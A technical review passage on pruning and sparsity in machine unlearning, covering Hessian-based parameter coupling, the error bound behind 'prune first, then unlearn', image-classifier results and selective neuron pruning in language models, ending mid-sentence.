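# Pruning, sparsity and neuron removal in machine unlearning, and what they show about dependencies between parameters

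## What unlearning, pruning and parameter dependency mean

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data, or a chosen skill, no longer affects what the model does. The model is almost always a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons, joined by weights. Weights are numbers that training adjusts until the network makes few errors. Pruning means setting some weights to zero or deleting whole neurons. Engineers first used it to make networks smaller and faster. In unlearning, if deleting a few weights removes an unwanted ability, the deletion also seems to show where the ability was. Whether it does depends a good deal on what it means for weights to depend on one another.

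### Removing data and removing a skill

A person may ask a company to delete their records after it has trained a model on them. European data-protection law backs such requests with a "right to be forgotten", and most early unlearning research tried to meet them. The forget set is the data whose influence the model should lose, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, on which the model should keep its performance. Retraining from scratch without the forget set is certain to work, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Most methods are therefore forms of approximate unlearning, which update the existing model with less computation and aim to approximate the result of retraining.

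Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the strict definition of unlearning in *Position*. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so retraining without the forget set can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the updated model follows the same probability distribution as these retrained models. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions, measured on either the weights or the outputs, is within a chosen tolerance.

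Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, use "unlearning" in a different sense, to mean removing an ability, such as writing computer code, from a large language model (a network trained to predict text). They have no retrained model to compare with, and it would be hard to list every passage that taught a model to code. Their forget set is a sample of the skill, and their retain set is a sample of what the model should still do. A removal succeeds if accuracy drops much more on the forget set than on the retain set.

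In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose calling the removal of specific examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of the whole concept that the examples represent. The reference model for a concept is one that never trained on any instance of it, whether or not that instance is in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "unlearning" for the removal of data. Earlier papers on pruning use "unlearning" for both aims, so a reader has to check which aim a paper has before comparing its results with those of other papers.

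Removing the influence of training examples and removing the concept they show can require very different changes to a model. Suppose the forget set holds a few ordinary photographs of cats from a collection of thousands. A model retrained without them will still recognise them, because it learned what cats look like from the other photographs. Removing the influence of those few therefore requires almost no change, while removing the concept "cat" requires a large one. Triantafillou and colleagues connect this to a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model predicts an example's given label if it trained on that example, minus the probability if it did not. Ordinary examples score near zero. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model would be unlikely to give that label without having trained on the photograph.

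### Why a higher forgetting score can be worse

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, judge data removal in image classifiers with four main measures, apart from running time:

- Unlearning accuracy is the error rate on the forget set, that is, one minus the accuracy there.
- Remaining accuracy is the accuracy on the retain set.
- Test accuracy is the accuracy on separate examples that the model never trained on.
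- The membership inference score comes from an attack in which someone guesses, here from the model's confidence, whether an example was in the training data. The score is the share of the forget set that the attack classes as never trained on.

Jia and colleagues warn against treating a higher unlearning accuracy, the share of the forget set that a model gets wrong, as better unlearning. The right score is that of a model retrained without the forget set, and it depends on which images are to be forgotten. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the forget set was a random tenth of the training images, the retrained model got only 5.41% of them wrong. Its error on the test images was nearly the same, 5.58%, as one would expect, since it had been trained on neither set. When the forget set was an entire class,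 the retrained model got 100% of it wrong.

Ranking the methods by unlearning accuracy alone would have put the wrong one first. When an unpruned network had to forget the random tenth, Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, had the highest unlearning accuracy of four approximate methods, at 7.84%. Plain fine-tuning, which trains the existing model a little longer on the retain set, scored 6.83%. But averaged over all four measures, fine-tuning came closest to the retrained model, with a mean gap of 2.74 percentage points, and Fisher forgetting was furthest away, at 5.08.

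Membership inference scores also need careful interpretation. When Jia and colleagues ran the attack on the retrained model, which had seen none of the images in the random forget set, it classed only 13.12% of them as unseen. A score of 13% on an unlearned model is therefore about right, and a score of 60% would mean that the method had overshot. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) treats both over-unlearning and under-unlearning as risks.

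Membership inference is the wrong test for skill removal. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an attacker may fail to detect that the forget examples were in the training data even though the model still knows the subject they came from. Low scores on the forget set are the goal here, but lower is not always better. Yoon and colleagues note that a model which refuses every question about the forget set gets a ROUGE score (the overlap between its answers and a reference text) near zero, whereas a retrained model might still give a partly correct answer. The sensible minimum for a skill is the score of a model that never learned it. A lower score suggests that the method suppressed the answers and may have left the underlying knowledge intact.

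### Pruning, masks and sparsity

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) defined deleting a weight as setting it to zero and freezing it there. A mask is a list with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight deleted. Multiplying the weights by the mask, entry by entry, gives the pruned network. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, so a 95%-sparse network keeps one weight in twenty.

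Masks can also be used in training, where a zero can mean "leave this weight unchanged" instead of "remove this weight". Localised unlearning uses masks this way: it picks the regions of the network thought to hold the unwanted knowledge and updates only those. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach.

Unstructured pruning zeroes individual weights anywhere in the network without changing its shape. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, channels (their counterpart in image networks) or attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another). Fang, Ma and colleagues (2023) explain in *DepGraph* that structured pruning makes the network physically smaller, so it needs less computation on ordinary hardware, while scattered zeros often need special chips or software to speed it up. Researchers who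 only want to know what a neuron does don't have to physically remove it. Pochinkov and Schoots delete a neuron by zeroing its incoming weights, its outgoing weights and its bias (a constant added to its input), so that it can no longer affect the rest of the network.

Pruning to compress a network and pruning to unlearn also differ in what they delete. Compression removes the weights that matter least, and the simplest rule is to delete the smallest. Jia and colleagues prune this way before unlearning because they found that sparse networks are easier to bring close to the result of retraining. Pochinkov and Schoots deliberately damage the network by removing the neurons that matter most to the forget set relative to the retain set.

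### Three meanings of dependency

Two weights can depend on each other structurally or functionally, and people also say that an ability depends on the weights that store it. These meanings are easy to confuse.

Parameters are structurally coupled when they must be removed together to keep the layers' shapes compatible. A neuron in the middle of a network has a row of weights leading into it in one layer and a column of weights leading out of it in the next. If only the row is deleted, the next layer still has a column for an input that no longer exists, so the column must be deleted too. In networks with shortcut connections, the coupling extends to further layers, which is why Fang and colleagues trace it automatically with a dependency graph.

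Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Two weights are functionally coupled if the effect on the loss of changing one depends on the value of the other. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, measures this coupling. Each diagonal entry gives the curvature of the loss along one weight, and each off-diagonal entry gives the interaction between two weights.

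Storage location means the weights in which training placed a given piece of information. Nobody can determine it by inspecting an ordinary model. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, point out that if researchers use one method to find the weights behind a fact, and then grade another method by whether it finds the same weights, they learn only whether the two methods agree. To avoid this problem, Boglioni and colleagues chose the location themselves before training. They split profiles of people from an existing synthetic collection into groups, and let the personal details of each group change only a preassigned 5% of the eligible weights.

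We can learn little about one of these matters from evidence about another. Structural couplings depend only on the architecture, so a network with random weights has exactly the same ones as its trained version. They therefore cannot show where training stored information. They also don't imply functional coupling. For example, if a neuron stays switched off on all of the data, its incoming and outgoing weights must still be removed together, but small changes to either don't change the loss, and the Hessian entry between them is zero.

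Storage need not follow neurons either. Boglioni and colleagues drew their 5% at random, weight by weight, and the models still memorised a good number of the planted details. No deletion of whole neurons could match a set of weights like that. (This is a fact about what training can do when somebody forces it. Ordinary training may well leave information in tidier places.)

Functional coupling, unlike structural coupling, depends on what the network has learned, but it also depends on the data used to compute the loss. The losses on the forget set and the retain set have different Hessians, and two weights may interact strongly in one and hardly at all in the other. Even a strong interaction on the forget set would only show that the two weights jointly affect the answer there, since one might hold the information and the other just pass it on.

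### A network with two weights

Functional coupling is easiest to see with numbers. Let a network have just two weights, w₁ and w₂. Training has left both at 1, and around that point the loss rises above its minimum by

(w₁ − 1)² + c(w₁ − 1)(w₂ − 1) + (w₂ − 1)².

The Hessian then has 2 in both diagonal entries and c in both off-diagonal entries. If c = 1, setting w₁ to zero while w₂ stays at 1 raises the loss by 1. With w₁ at zero, the loss is 1 − (w₂ − 1) + (w₂ − 1)², which is lowest at w₂ = 1.5, where it equals 0.75. Moving w₂ from 1 to 1.5 therefore removes a quarter of the increase. If c = 0, the middle term vanishes, the best value for w₂ is still 1, and changing w₂ cannot compensate for removing w₁.

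| Rise in the loss | c = 1 | c = 0 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove w₁, hold w₂ at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove w₁, let w₂ adjust | 0.75 (w₂ = 1.5) | 1 (w₂ = 1) | 0.75 (w₂ = 0.5) |
| Remove both | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The top row shows that removing either w₁ or w₂ alone, with the other held fixed, raises the loss by the same amount in all three networks. But removing both raises it three times as much in one network as in another. When c = −1, removing w₂ after w₁ does not raise the loss any further.

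Le Cun and colleagues deliberately dropped the cross terms (the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian) to keep the calculation feasible, since the full Hessian of their digit-reading network, with some 2,600 adjustable weights, had about 6.5 million entries. They estimated the rise in loss from deleting one weight as half its diagonal Hessian entry times the square of the weight (1 in the example), and the rise from deleting many as the sum of these estimates. The sum matched the real rise up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the weights, and was too low after that. They attributed the gap to the cross terms, which mattered more as deletions accumulated, and to the quadratic approximation, which became less accurate as they deleted larger weights.

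Three years later Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian. They estimated the increase in error from deleting a weight, with all the others free to adjust, as the square of the weight divided by twice its diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian. In the example with c = 1 that entry is 2/3, which gives 0.75 again. Every problem they examined had a strongly non-diagonal Hessian. One of their networks had nine weights and computed exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Deleting its smallest weight, or the weight that the diagonal estimate selected, left a network that further training could not repair. Deleting the weight that their formula selected, and adjusting the rest, left no error. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, addressed the problem in the bottom row of the table by choosing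 the weights to delete as a set, so that their effects cancel as far as possible.

*Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes a layer-by-layer version of the Hassibi and Stork method that aims to preserve each layer's activity. Its Hessian is built from a table of how strongly the layer's inputs occur together, and when one weight is removed, weights on correlated inputs take over its contribution. So two weights into the same neuron are coupled if the signals they carry tend to be active together. This coupling helps explain redundancy, but it doesn't show which training examples gave rise to the signals.

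This arithmetic assumes that the network is at a minimum of its loss and that the changes are small enough for the quadratic formula to hold. Removing a sizeable share of a language model's neurons probably makes both assumptions less accurate.

### From what was lost to where it was

The inference being tested is that if a model loses an ability when certain weights are removed, those weights held the ability. The loss can also have other explanations.

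If removing weights stops a model from giving an answer, those weights may have connected the stored information to the answer, in which case the information is still in the model but the model cannot retrieve it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) gives a related warning, using a simulated computer chip that ran three video games. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games from starting. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and are not specific to any game, so it would be wrong to conclude from this result that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors".

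The cut may also have damaged the model as a whole, so that it does worse on everything, including the forget set. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), a study that deletes weights from language models to see which ones help predict brain activity, lists this among its limitations. It suggests comparing removals that do equal overall damage but delete different weights.

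Deleted weights can also look irrelevant when they were not, because other parts of the network compensate and the ability survives. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this compensation in four language models and traced it to components that had already been opposing a signal, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition. Information can also survive because the network carries it in more than one form. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction in a network's activity from which a simple classifier could read some quantity, then trained a new classifier on what was left. The new classifier recovered the original accuracy in every case. Under those conditions, neither a large drop in performance nor the lack of one can show whether the model needed the quantity.

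## The view that sparse networks are easier to bring close to retraining

An engineer can prune a network before unlearning without knowing where it stored anything. Jia and colleagues call this "prune first, then unlearn". They delete most of the weights, then run an ordinary approximate unlearning method on the rest. They argue that this produces a model closer to a retrained one than the same method would produce from the full, or dense, network. Their evidence is a mathematical bound and many experiments on image classifiers. The experiments mostly support the claim, but the bound explains rather little of the experimental results.

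### The four methods

Jia and colleagues tested four approximate methods that other researchers had developed for dense networks.

Fine-tuning on the retain set lasted ten epochs (passes through the data). It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old abilities while they train on something else.

Gradient ascent makes the model worse on the forget set by moving the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that set rises fastest. This is the opposite of what training does. Here it runs for five epochs, and nothing in the procedure preserves the model's performance on the retain set.

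Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights. It uses the Fisher information to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions on the retain set are to each weight, and adds less noise to the weights that affect those predictions most.

Influence unlearning estimates in one step how the weights would have differed if the forget set had been left out of training. It multiplies the change in the gradient by the inverse Hessian, which Hassibi and Stork used for pruning. This accounts for functional coupling, because deleting an example that affected one weight also changes the best values of the weights coupled to that weight. The exact inverse takes too much computation for a real network, so Jia and colleagues approximated it from gradients. They also raised the importance of the remaining examples to keep the total importance the same, which improved the results.

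On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent took about 2% as long as retraining, fine-tuning 6%, influence unlearning 8% and Fisher forgetting 90%.

### From training updates to an error bound

The bound extends an analysis by Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, who asked how far the weights of a cheaply unlearned model end up from those of a retrained one. They began with ordinary training. Each step takes an example, computes the gradient of the loss on it, and moves the weights a short way against that gradient. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, η the learning rate (which sets the length of the move) and g₀ the gradient on the first example. The first step gives

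θ₁ = θ₀ − ηg₀.

The second step uses a gradient taken at θ₁, after the weights have moved. If g₁ and H₁ are the second example's gradient and Hessian at θ₀, its gradient at θ₁ is approximately g₁ − ηH₁g₀, and so

θ₂ ≈ θ₀ − η(g₀ + g₁) + η²H₁g₀.

Continuing for t steps, and dropping terms with η³ or higher powers because η is usually well below 1, gives

θₜ ≈ θ₀ − η Σ gᵢ + η² Σ Hᵢ(g₀ + … + gᵢ₋₁).

In the first sum, each example contributes a separate gradient. To unlearn an example, Thudi and colleagues add back η times its gradient, once for each time training used it. The second sum is harder to undo because each term combines two examples, an earlier one that moved the weights and a later one whose gradient changed as a result. They calculated that, when each training step uses one example, removing every term that involves a given example would take at least as much computation as training.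 They therefore leave the second sum in place and treat its size as the error.

A network with a single weight shows where the error comes from. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the learning rate η is 0.1, and two examples have the losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 2)². Training on the first example moves the weight to 0.1, and training on the second then moves it to 0.29. Retraining without the first example would give 0.2. Adding back the first example's gradient, multiplied by η, gives 0.19, an error of 0.01. The error arises because the first example had already moved the weight towards the second example's target, so the second step was 0.19 instead of 0.2.

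To estimate the second sum cheaply, Thudi and colleagues made two replacements. In place of the partial sum g₀ + … + gᵢ₋₁ they put a proportional share of the total movement, (i/t)(θₜ − θ₀). In place of each Hessian they put its largest singular value σ, which is the most that multiplying by the matrix can lengthen any vector. Adding up i/t over all the steps gives (t − 1)/2, so the error is at most about

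½ η² (t − 1) σ ‖θₜ − θ₀‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The first replacement contains a mistake. The total movement is −η times the sum of the gradients, so the sum is the movement divided by −η, and the bound should begin with η instead of η². In the one-weight example, the printed formula gives 0.00145, which cannot be a bound because it is below the true error of 0.01. The corrected formula gives 0.0145. Jia and colleagues carried the η² over. The mistake doesn't affect comparisons between a dense network and a sparse one trained at the same learning rate.

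Jia and colleagues then added a mask m, fixed before training starts. The deleted weights stay at zero throughout, so the mask multiplies every term of the expansion, and the bound becomes

e(m) = O(η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ · σ(m)).

Here ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication, O omits constant factors, and σ(m) is meant to be the largest singular value among the surviving weights. With nothing pruned, this is the bound for a dense network. Pruning can lower only the last two factors.

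### How much pruning lowers the bound

Suppose a network has N weights and training moves each by the same distance d. The weight vector then moves a distance of d√N. If pruning keeps 5% of the weights, this distance falls to d√(0.05N), which is 0.22 times the original. If pruning keeps 10%, the factor is 0.32.

Magnitude pruning probably gives a smaller reduction than this, because it keeps the weights that are largest after training. Weights usually start near zero, so a large final weight has generally moved a long way. If the surviving 5% account for half of the total squared movement, the factor is √0.5, or about 0.71.

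A sparse network also has to fit the same data with fewer weights, so each may have to move further during training. If each remaining weight moved about 4.5 times as far as in the dense network, the whole gain from even movement would disappear. The bound therefore guarantees that the error falls as sparsity rises only if the remaining weights move as they would have in the dense network. Jia and colleagues read it without this condition.

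Jia and colleagues define the curvature factor σ(m) as the largest singular value σⱼ for which weight j survives pruning. This pairs each singular value with one weight, which works only if the Hessian is diagonal, meaning that no two weights are functionally coupled. In general, a singular value corresponds to a direction that combines many weights, so the definition needs correcting.

In the earlier network with two weights and coupling c, the Hessian has singular values 3 and 1 when c = 1. The larger corresponds to moving both weights in the same direction, and the smaller to moving them in opposite directions. Neither corresponds to w₁ or w₂ alone, so deleting w₁ does not determine which singular value to keep.

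The largest singular value of the submatrix over the kept weights solves this problem. In the proof, the mask multiplies both the gradients that go into the Hessian and the result that comes out, so only the rows and columns of the surviving weights matter. Deleting the other rows and columns can never raise the largest singular value, since it only limits which vectors can go in and shortens those that come out. In the example with c = 1, deleting w₁ lowers the factor from 3 to 2. With c = 0 it is 2 before and after. So the corrected factor never rises if the Hessian is otherwise the same, but it need not fall either. (The Hessian may not be the same, since the sparse network's Hessian is taken at a point where the deleted weights are zero.)

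*ModHiFi* (Kashyap, Murti and colleagues, 2025) needs a similar assumption about whole channels and neurons. It scores each one by how well that channel or neuron alone can reproduce its layer's output, and proves that choosing the highest scorers is optimal if the signals are uncorrelated. When signals are correlated, finding the best set is NP-complete, which in practice rules out an exact search in a large layer.

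### What the bound implies about coupling

Functional coupling between weights contributes to the error. When training on an early example changes one weight, the off-diagonal entries of a later example's Hessian determine how that change affects the gradients of other weights. Deleting a weight removes its couplings to all the others.

But σ reduces the whole Hessian to one number. A diagonal Hessian with entries 3 and 1 has no coupling, yet it gives the same σ as the coupled network above, so a low bound doesn't show that the weights act independently. A drop in the bound after pruning also doesn't show that the deleted weights held information about the forget set. If the weights move evenly, a random mask would shrink the movement factor exactly as much as a carefully chosen one. The argument would hold even if information about every example were spread across the entire network.

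### How far the bound applies

The bound is on the distance between weights, which is an imperfect measure of unlearning. Thudi and colleagues chose it because two models with nearly the same weights must give nearly the same outputs. But models with very different weights can also give the same outputs, because swapping two neurons along with their weights can change the weights a lot without changing any output. Thudi and colleagues also compared weight distance with a membership inference score after unlearning, in 27 training set-ups, and found correlations of −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. So bringing a model's weights closer to those of the retrained model doesn't necessarily improve its membership inference score.

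The formula is loose even as an estimate of weight distance. For DistilBERT, a small language model that Thudi and colleagues trained to classify film reviews, it gave 85.1 when the measured distance was 4.35. This must be partly because the formula includes the whole second sum, while only a small share of the terms in that sum involve the deleted example. But the formula ranked training runs well. When Thudi and colleagues varied the length of training on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the true distance was 0.93 or higher.

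They also reduced the movement factor without pruning, by penalizing the spread of the network's output scores. On DistilBERT, a moderate penalty reduced the true distance from 4.35 to 0.57 and left accuracy at about 92%. This is decent evidence for the movement part of the argument, but it also means that sparsity is only one way to get the benefit. On ResNet-18, however, the strongest penalty lowered the formula's value from 132 to 12 but also reduced test accuracy from 77% to 35%.

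The experiments of Jia and colleagues differ from the theory in several ways. The theory covers removing one example by adding back gradients computed at the starting weights, but in the experiments they removed a tenth of the training set or a whole class, and ran gradient ascent from the trained weights. The theory also assumes a mask fixed in advance. They chose theirs based on the sizes of weights already trained on the forget set, so the mask may contain some information about that set. The proof does not cover the three other methods.

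### Results at 95% sparsity

In their main experiment, Jia and colleagues deleted 95% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ran each method ten times, and averaged the gap to retraining over their four measures.

Sparsity made the largest difference when fine-tuning was used to forget a class. A retrained model had 100% error on that class, while fine-tuning produced 22.5% error in a dense network and 73.6% in a sparse one. The average gap from retraining fell from 25.8 percentage points to 11.5. Influence unlearning came closer to retraining, and its gap fell from 5.4 points to 1.1. The gains were smaller when the forget set was a random tenth of the images, where the gap for fine-tuning fell from 2.74 points to 1.92.

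The reference in these comparisons changes along with the network, because each sparse network is compared with a retrained model that is also 95% sparse. In class forgetting, that model had a test accuracy of 91.8%, about three points below the dense retrained model's 94.8%. In random forgetting, it lost about one point. A method could therefore appear to improve because the reference got worse, so the third and sixth columns below compare the same sparse networks with the dense retrained model, using the published averages.

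| Average gap (points) | Class, dense | Class, sparse | Class, sparse against dense reference | Random, dense | Random, sparse | Random, sparse against dense reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 25.78 | 11.50 | 11.00 | 2.74 | 1.92 | 1.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.12 | 6.41 | 7.17 | 4.26 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
| Fisher forgetting | 5.32 | 1.98 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 4.50 | 4.85 |
| Influence unlearning | 5.41 | 1.10 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 3.08 | 3.26 |

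Seven of the eight improvements remain when the reference changes. The exception is gradient ascent on a whole class, where the small gain disappears. This is awkward for the theory, because the bound describes gradient ascent. Pruning did increase forgetting, raising the error on the class from 93.1% to 98.1%. But accuracy on the retain set fell from 92.6% to 87.7%, which cancelled most of the gain.

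An average over four scores can hide a bad failure on one of them. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) use a stricter summary in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*. They subtract the accuracy gap on each of the forget, retain and test sets from 1 and multiply the three results, so a perfect match scores 1. In class forgetting, 95% sparsity raises the score for fine-tuning from 0.22 to 0.72 and for influence unlearning from 0.83 to 0.96, with the sparse retrained model as the reference. The score for gradient ascent goes from 0.79 to 0.78.

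A plausible reason for the large gain for fine-tuning is that a sparse network has less spare capacity. In a dense network, fine-tuning on the retain set can leave the weights that recognise the missing class almost unchanged, since the network already fits the retain set nearly perfectly. In a sparse network, more of those weights also help recognise the other classes, so further training would change them. This explanation relies on shared weights, which don't appear in the bound, and the experiments don't test it directly.

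An experiment with backdoors separates the effect of pruning from the effect of unlearning. Jia and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the training data so that a small patch in an image would make the network give a label of the attacker's choice. After pruning alone, the attack still worked every time at every level of sparsity they tried. Fine-tuning then weakened the attack, most clearly once sparsity reached about 90%. The small share of weights that survived pruning was evidently enough to hold the whole backdoor, so pruning helped by making fine-tuning more effective.

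Extreme sparsity has costs. At 99% the networks forgot well but started to lose accuracy on the retain set and the test set.

### A penalty in place of pruning

Pruning first means choosing a level of sparsity in advance. Jia and colleagues also tried a variant that skips this choice and starts from the dense network. It minimises

fine-tuning loss on the retain set + γ‖θ‖₁,

where ‖θ‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is. Weights that matter to the retain set resist the pull, because shrinking them raises the loss, and the others drift towards zero. The variant never actually deletes a weight.

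The timing of the penalty mattered a lot. The experiment compared a constant γ of about 0.0005 with one that grew steadily from near zero and one that started at twice the constant value and declined. The forget set was again a random tenth of CIFAR-10.

| | Forget-set error | Membership inference score | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 5.41 | 13.12 | 100.00 | 94.42 | 0 |
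| Plain fine-tuning | 6.83 | 14.97 | 96.61 | 90.13 | 2.74 |
| Constant penalty | 6.60 | 14.64 | 96.51 | 87.30 | 3.33 |
| Growing penalty | 3.80 | 8.75 | 97.13 | 90.63 | 3.16 |
| Declining penalty | 5.35 | 12.71 | 97.39 | 91.26 | 1.56 |

Only the declining penalty beat plain fine-tuning on average. With a constant penalty, the network lost seven points of test accuracy. Jia and colleagues conclude that it is best to encourage sparsity early and then let the network recover its accuracy on the retain set. All three versions took about two and a half minutes, compared with 42 minutes for retraining.

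With the declining penalty, the variant also made the network forget a CIFAR-10 class completely, though test accuracy fell by 1.4 points. This was better than pruning followed by fine-tuning, which left the network recognising about a quarter of the class. But besides creating small weights, an L1 penalty shifts all of the weights during fine-tuning, including those that survive, and this could itself erase details of the forget set. The variant's success is therefore weaker evidence for sparsity than the comparison between pruned and dense networks. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee for the variant.

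### Other image networks

The paper's appendices repeat the test on other networks and other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection of photographs. The table gives the results for fine-tuning after the removal of a class, with average gaps calculated from the four published scores.

| Data and network | Sparsity | Forget-set error, dense → sparse | Average gap, dense → sparse |
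|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20s | 90% | 83.1 → 91.7 | 5.6 → 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95% | 22.5 → 73.6 | 25.8 → 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95% | 49.8 → 57.8 | 16.5 → 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 95% | 28.0 → 34.9 | 27.7 → 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 95% | 15.0 → 46.4 | 30.0 → 22.6 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 95% | 11.5 → 51.9 | 25.7 → 12.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 83% | 63.6 → 74.7 | 17.2 → 11.0 |

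Sparsity helped in every row, but by very different amounts. The gap fell by more than half for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the main example and one of the best cases, but by only about a sixth for ResNet-50, the largest of the three ResNets. Gradient ascent on ResNet-50 hardly changed, from 6.0 to 5.9. Three ResNets are too few to establish a trend with size, but these results give no reason to expect larger gains in larger models.

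A sparse network can get closer to retraining than a dense one and still be far from it. When Jia and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-100, the retrained sparse model misclassified 27.6% of the removed images. After fine-tuning, the sparse network misclassified 8.4% of them, compared with 0.8% for the dense network, but it evidently still retained most of what it should have lost. The L1 variant did much better, with an error of 20.8% against 24.8% for the retrained dense model.

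An average over a random forget set is also a poor measure of how well a method unlearns the hardest examples. Zhao and colleagues describe fine-tuning, with or without the L1 penalty, as often effective for examples that a network has barely memorised. They found that only a small share of examples are highly memorised, in both transformers and older image networks. A method could therefore score well on a random tenth of the data while failing on the few examples whose removal should change the model most.

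### Transformers, and the order of the two steps

Jia and colleagues tried the L1 variant on a Swin transformer, an image model of the same general type as today's language models, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning alone produced an error of only 8.6% on the class to be forgotten. Adding the penalty raised this to 98.8%, and test accuracy stayed within a tenth of a point of the retrained model's. The network's test accuracy was only about 80% because it had not been pretrained on a larger dataset.

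Later results on a pretrained Swin transformer are less encouraging for pruning first. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, used structured pruning, removing half of the channels in each layer of ResNet-18 and a fifth in the transformer. Their reference was a model retrained without the forget set and then pruned. They combined pruning with SFRon, a recent gradient-based unlearning method, in both orders. With a random tenth of the data to forget, pruning ResNet-18 first and unlearning second left an average gap of 6.70 points over three accuracy scores. Unlearning first and pruning second left 0.07. For the transformer, on a collection called TinyImageNet, the figures were 4.24 and 0.62. (The L1 variant, which they ran as a baseline, also did badly on this transformer.)

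This result may not overturn the advice to prune first, because the order of the steps also decided which kind of training came last. The pruning procedure ends with a long round of fine-tuning to restore accuracy, which could repair damage from unlearning if pruning came second. Nothing repaired that damage when unlearning came second, and the forget-set error of ResNet-18 rose to 20.9%, well above the target of 6.0%.

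Tai and colleagues also pruned networks without any separate unlearning step, and these were close to the reference too, with gaps of 0.43 for ResNet-18 and 0.59 for the transformer. They present this as a baseline that fails to erase the data. However, the fine-tuning seems to have left out the forget set, because in the class-forgetting version the same procedure produced networks that misclassified every image of the forgotten class. If so, the baseline is pruning followed by fine-tuning on the retain set, which is the simplest form of what Jia and colleagues recommend. Its success is consistent with their view but can't confirm it, because every network in the comparison was pruned to the same degree, and a dense network given the same long fine-tuning might have done as well.

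The close scores may partly reflect an easy test, since the average gap in this experiment covers only accuracy, not membership inference. Tai and colleagues also measured how much each ResNet-18's predicted probabilities differed from the reference model's. The difference was 0.24 with pruning first, 0.22 with unlearning first and 0.20 with no separate unlearning step, so the order of the steps made little difference on this measure.

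### Language models

Jia and colleagues say they did not test their approach on language and that large language models need separate study. Two years later, *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) still described unlearning on sparse models as little explored. A direct test would apply the same unlearning method to a dense and a sparse language model, then compare each with a retrained version. The closest evidence comes from experiments on related questions.

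*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing attention heads that contributed little to a general language task substantially reduced how much training text GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models reproduced word for word. Performance on the task stayed about the same or improved. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced the copying further. In one test on GPT-2-XL, 330 memorised passages remained after random pruning and 473 after targeted pruning. But random pruning also severely damaged the model, raising its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 10 to 147. The targeted result suggests that pruning can weaken memorisation without general damage. It doesn't show that unlearning would be easier in a pruned model, or that a pruned model resembles one that was never trained on the passages.

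*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) provides evidence against this view. It compared dense and pruned versions of three small Gemma and Llama models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into recurring patterns called features. Pruning individual weights mostly destroyed generic features that were active on many inputs and tended to preserve specialised ones. If the information to be forgotten is specialised, as a person's details would be, pruning before unlearning could remove many generic features and leave that information in place.

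The same experiments went up to 60% sparsity, while Jia and colleagues used 95% on their small image classifiers. If training had moved all the weights equally, deleting 60% of them would reduce the movement factor in the bound to √0.4, or about 0.63, of its original value, and deleting 95% would reduce it to about 0.22.

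## The view that skills sit in separable neurons

Pruning before unlearning may help regardless of what the deleted weights did. Pochinkov and Schoots instead chose which neurons to delete based on their function. They argue that some neurons in a language model matter much more for one task than for others, so deleting those neurons removes one skill and leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. If Pochinkov and Schoots are right, trained networks are at least partly modular, and neurons are a sensible place to look for a stored ability. Their experiments show large differences between neurons but don't identify a group that serves only one skill.

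### How selective pruning chooses neurons

The method, selective pruning, compares how active each neuron is on the forget set and on the retain set. Pochinkov and Schoots run both through the model and record each neuron's activation (its output) for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Most neurons have activations near zero on most tokens, so they assume that zero carries no information. They tried four measures of how important a neuron is to a sample:

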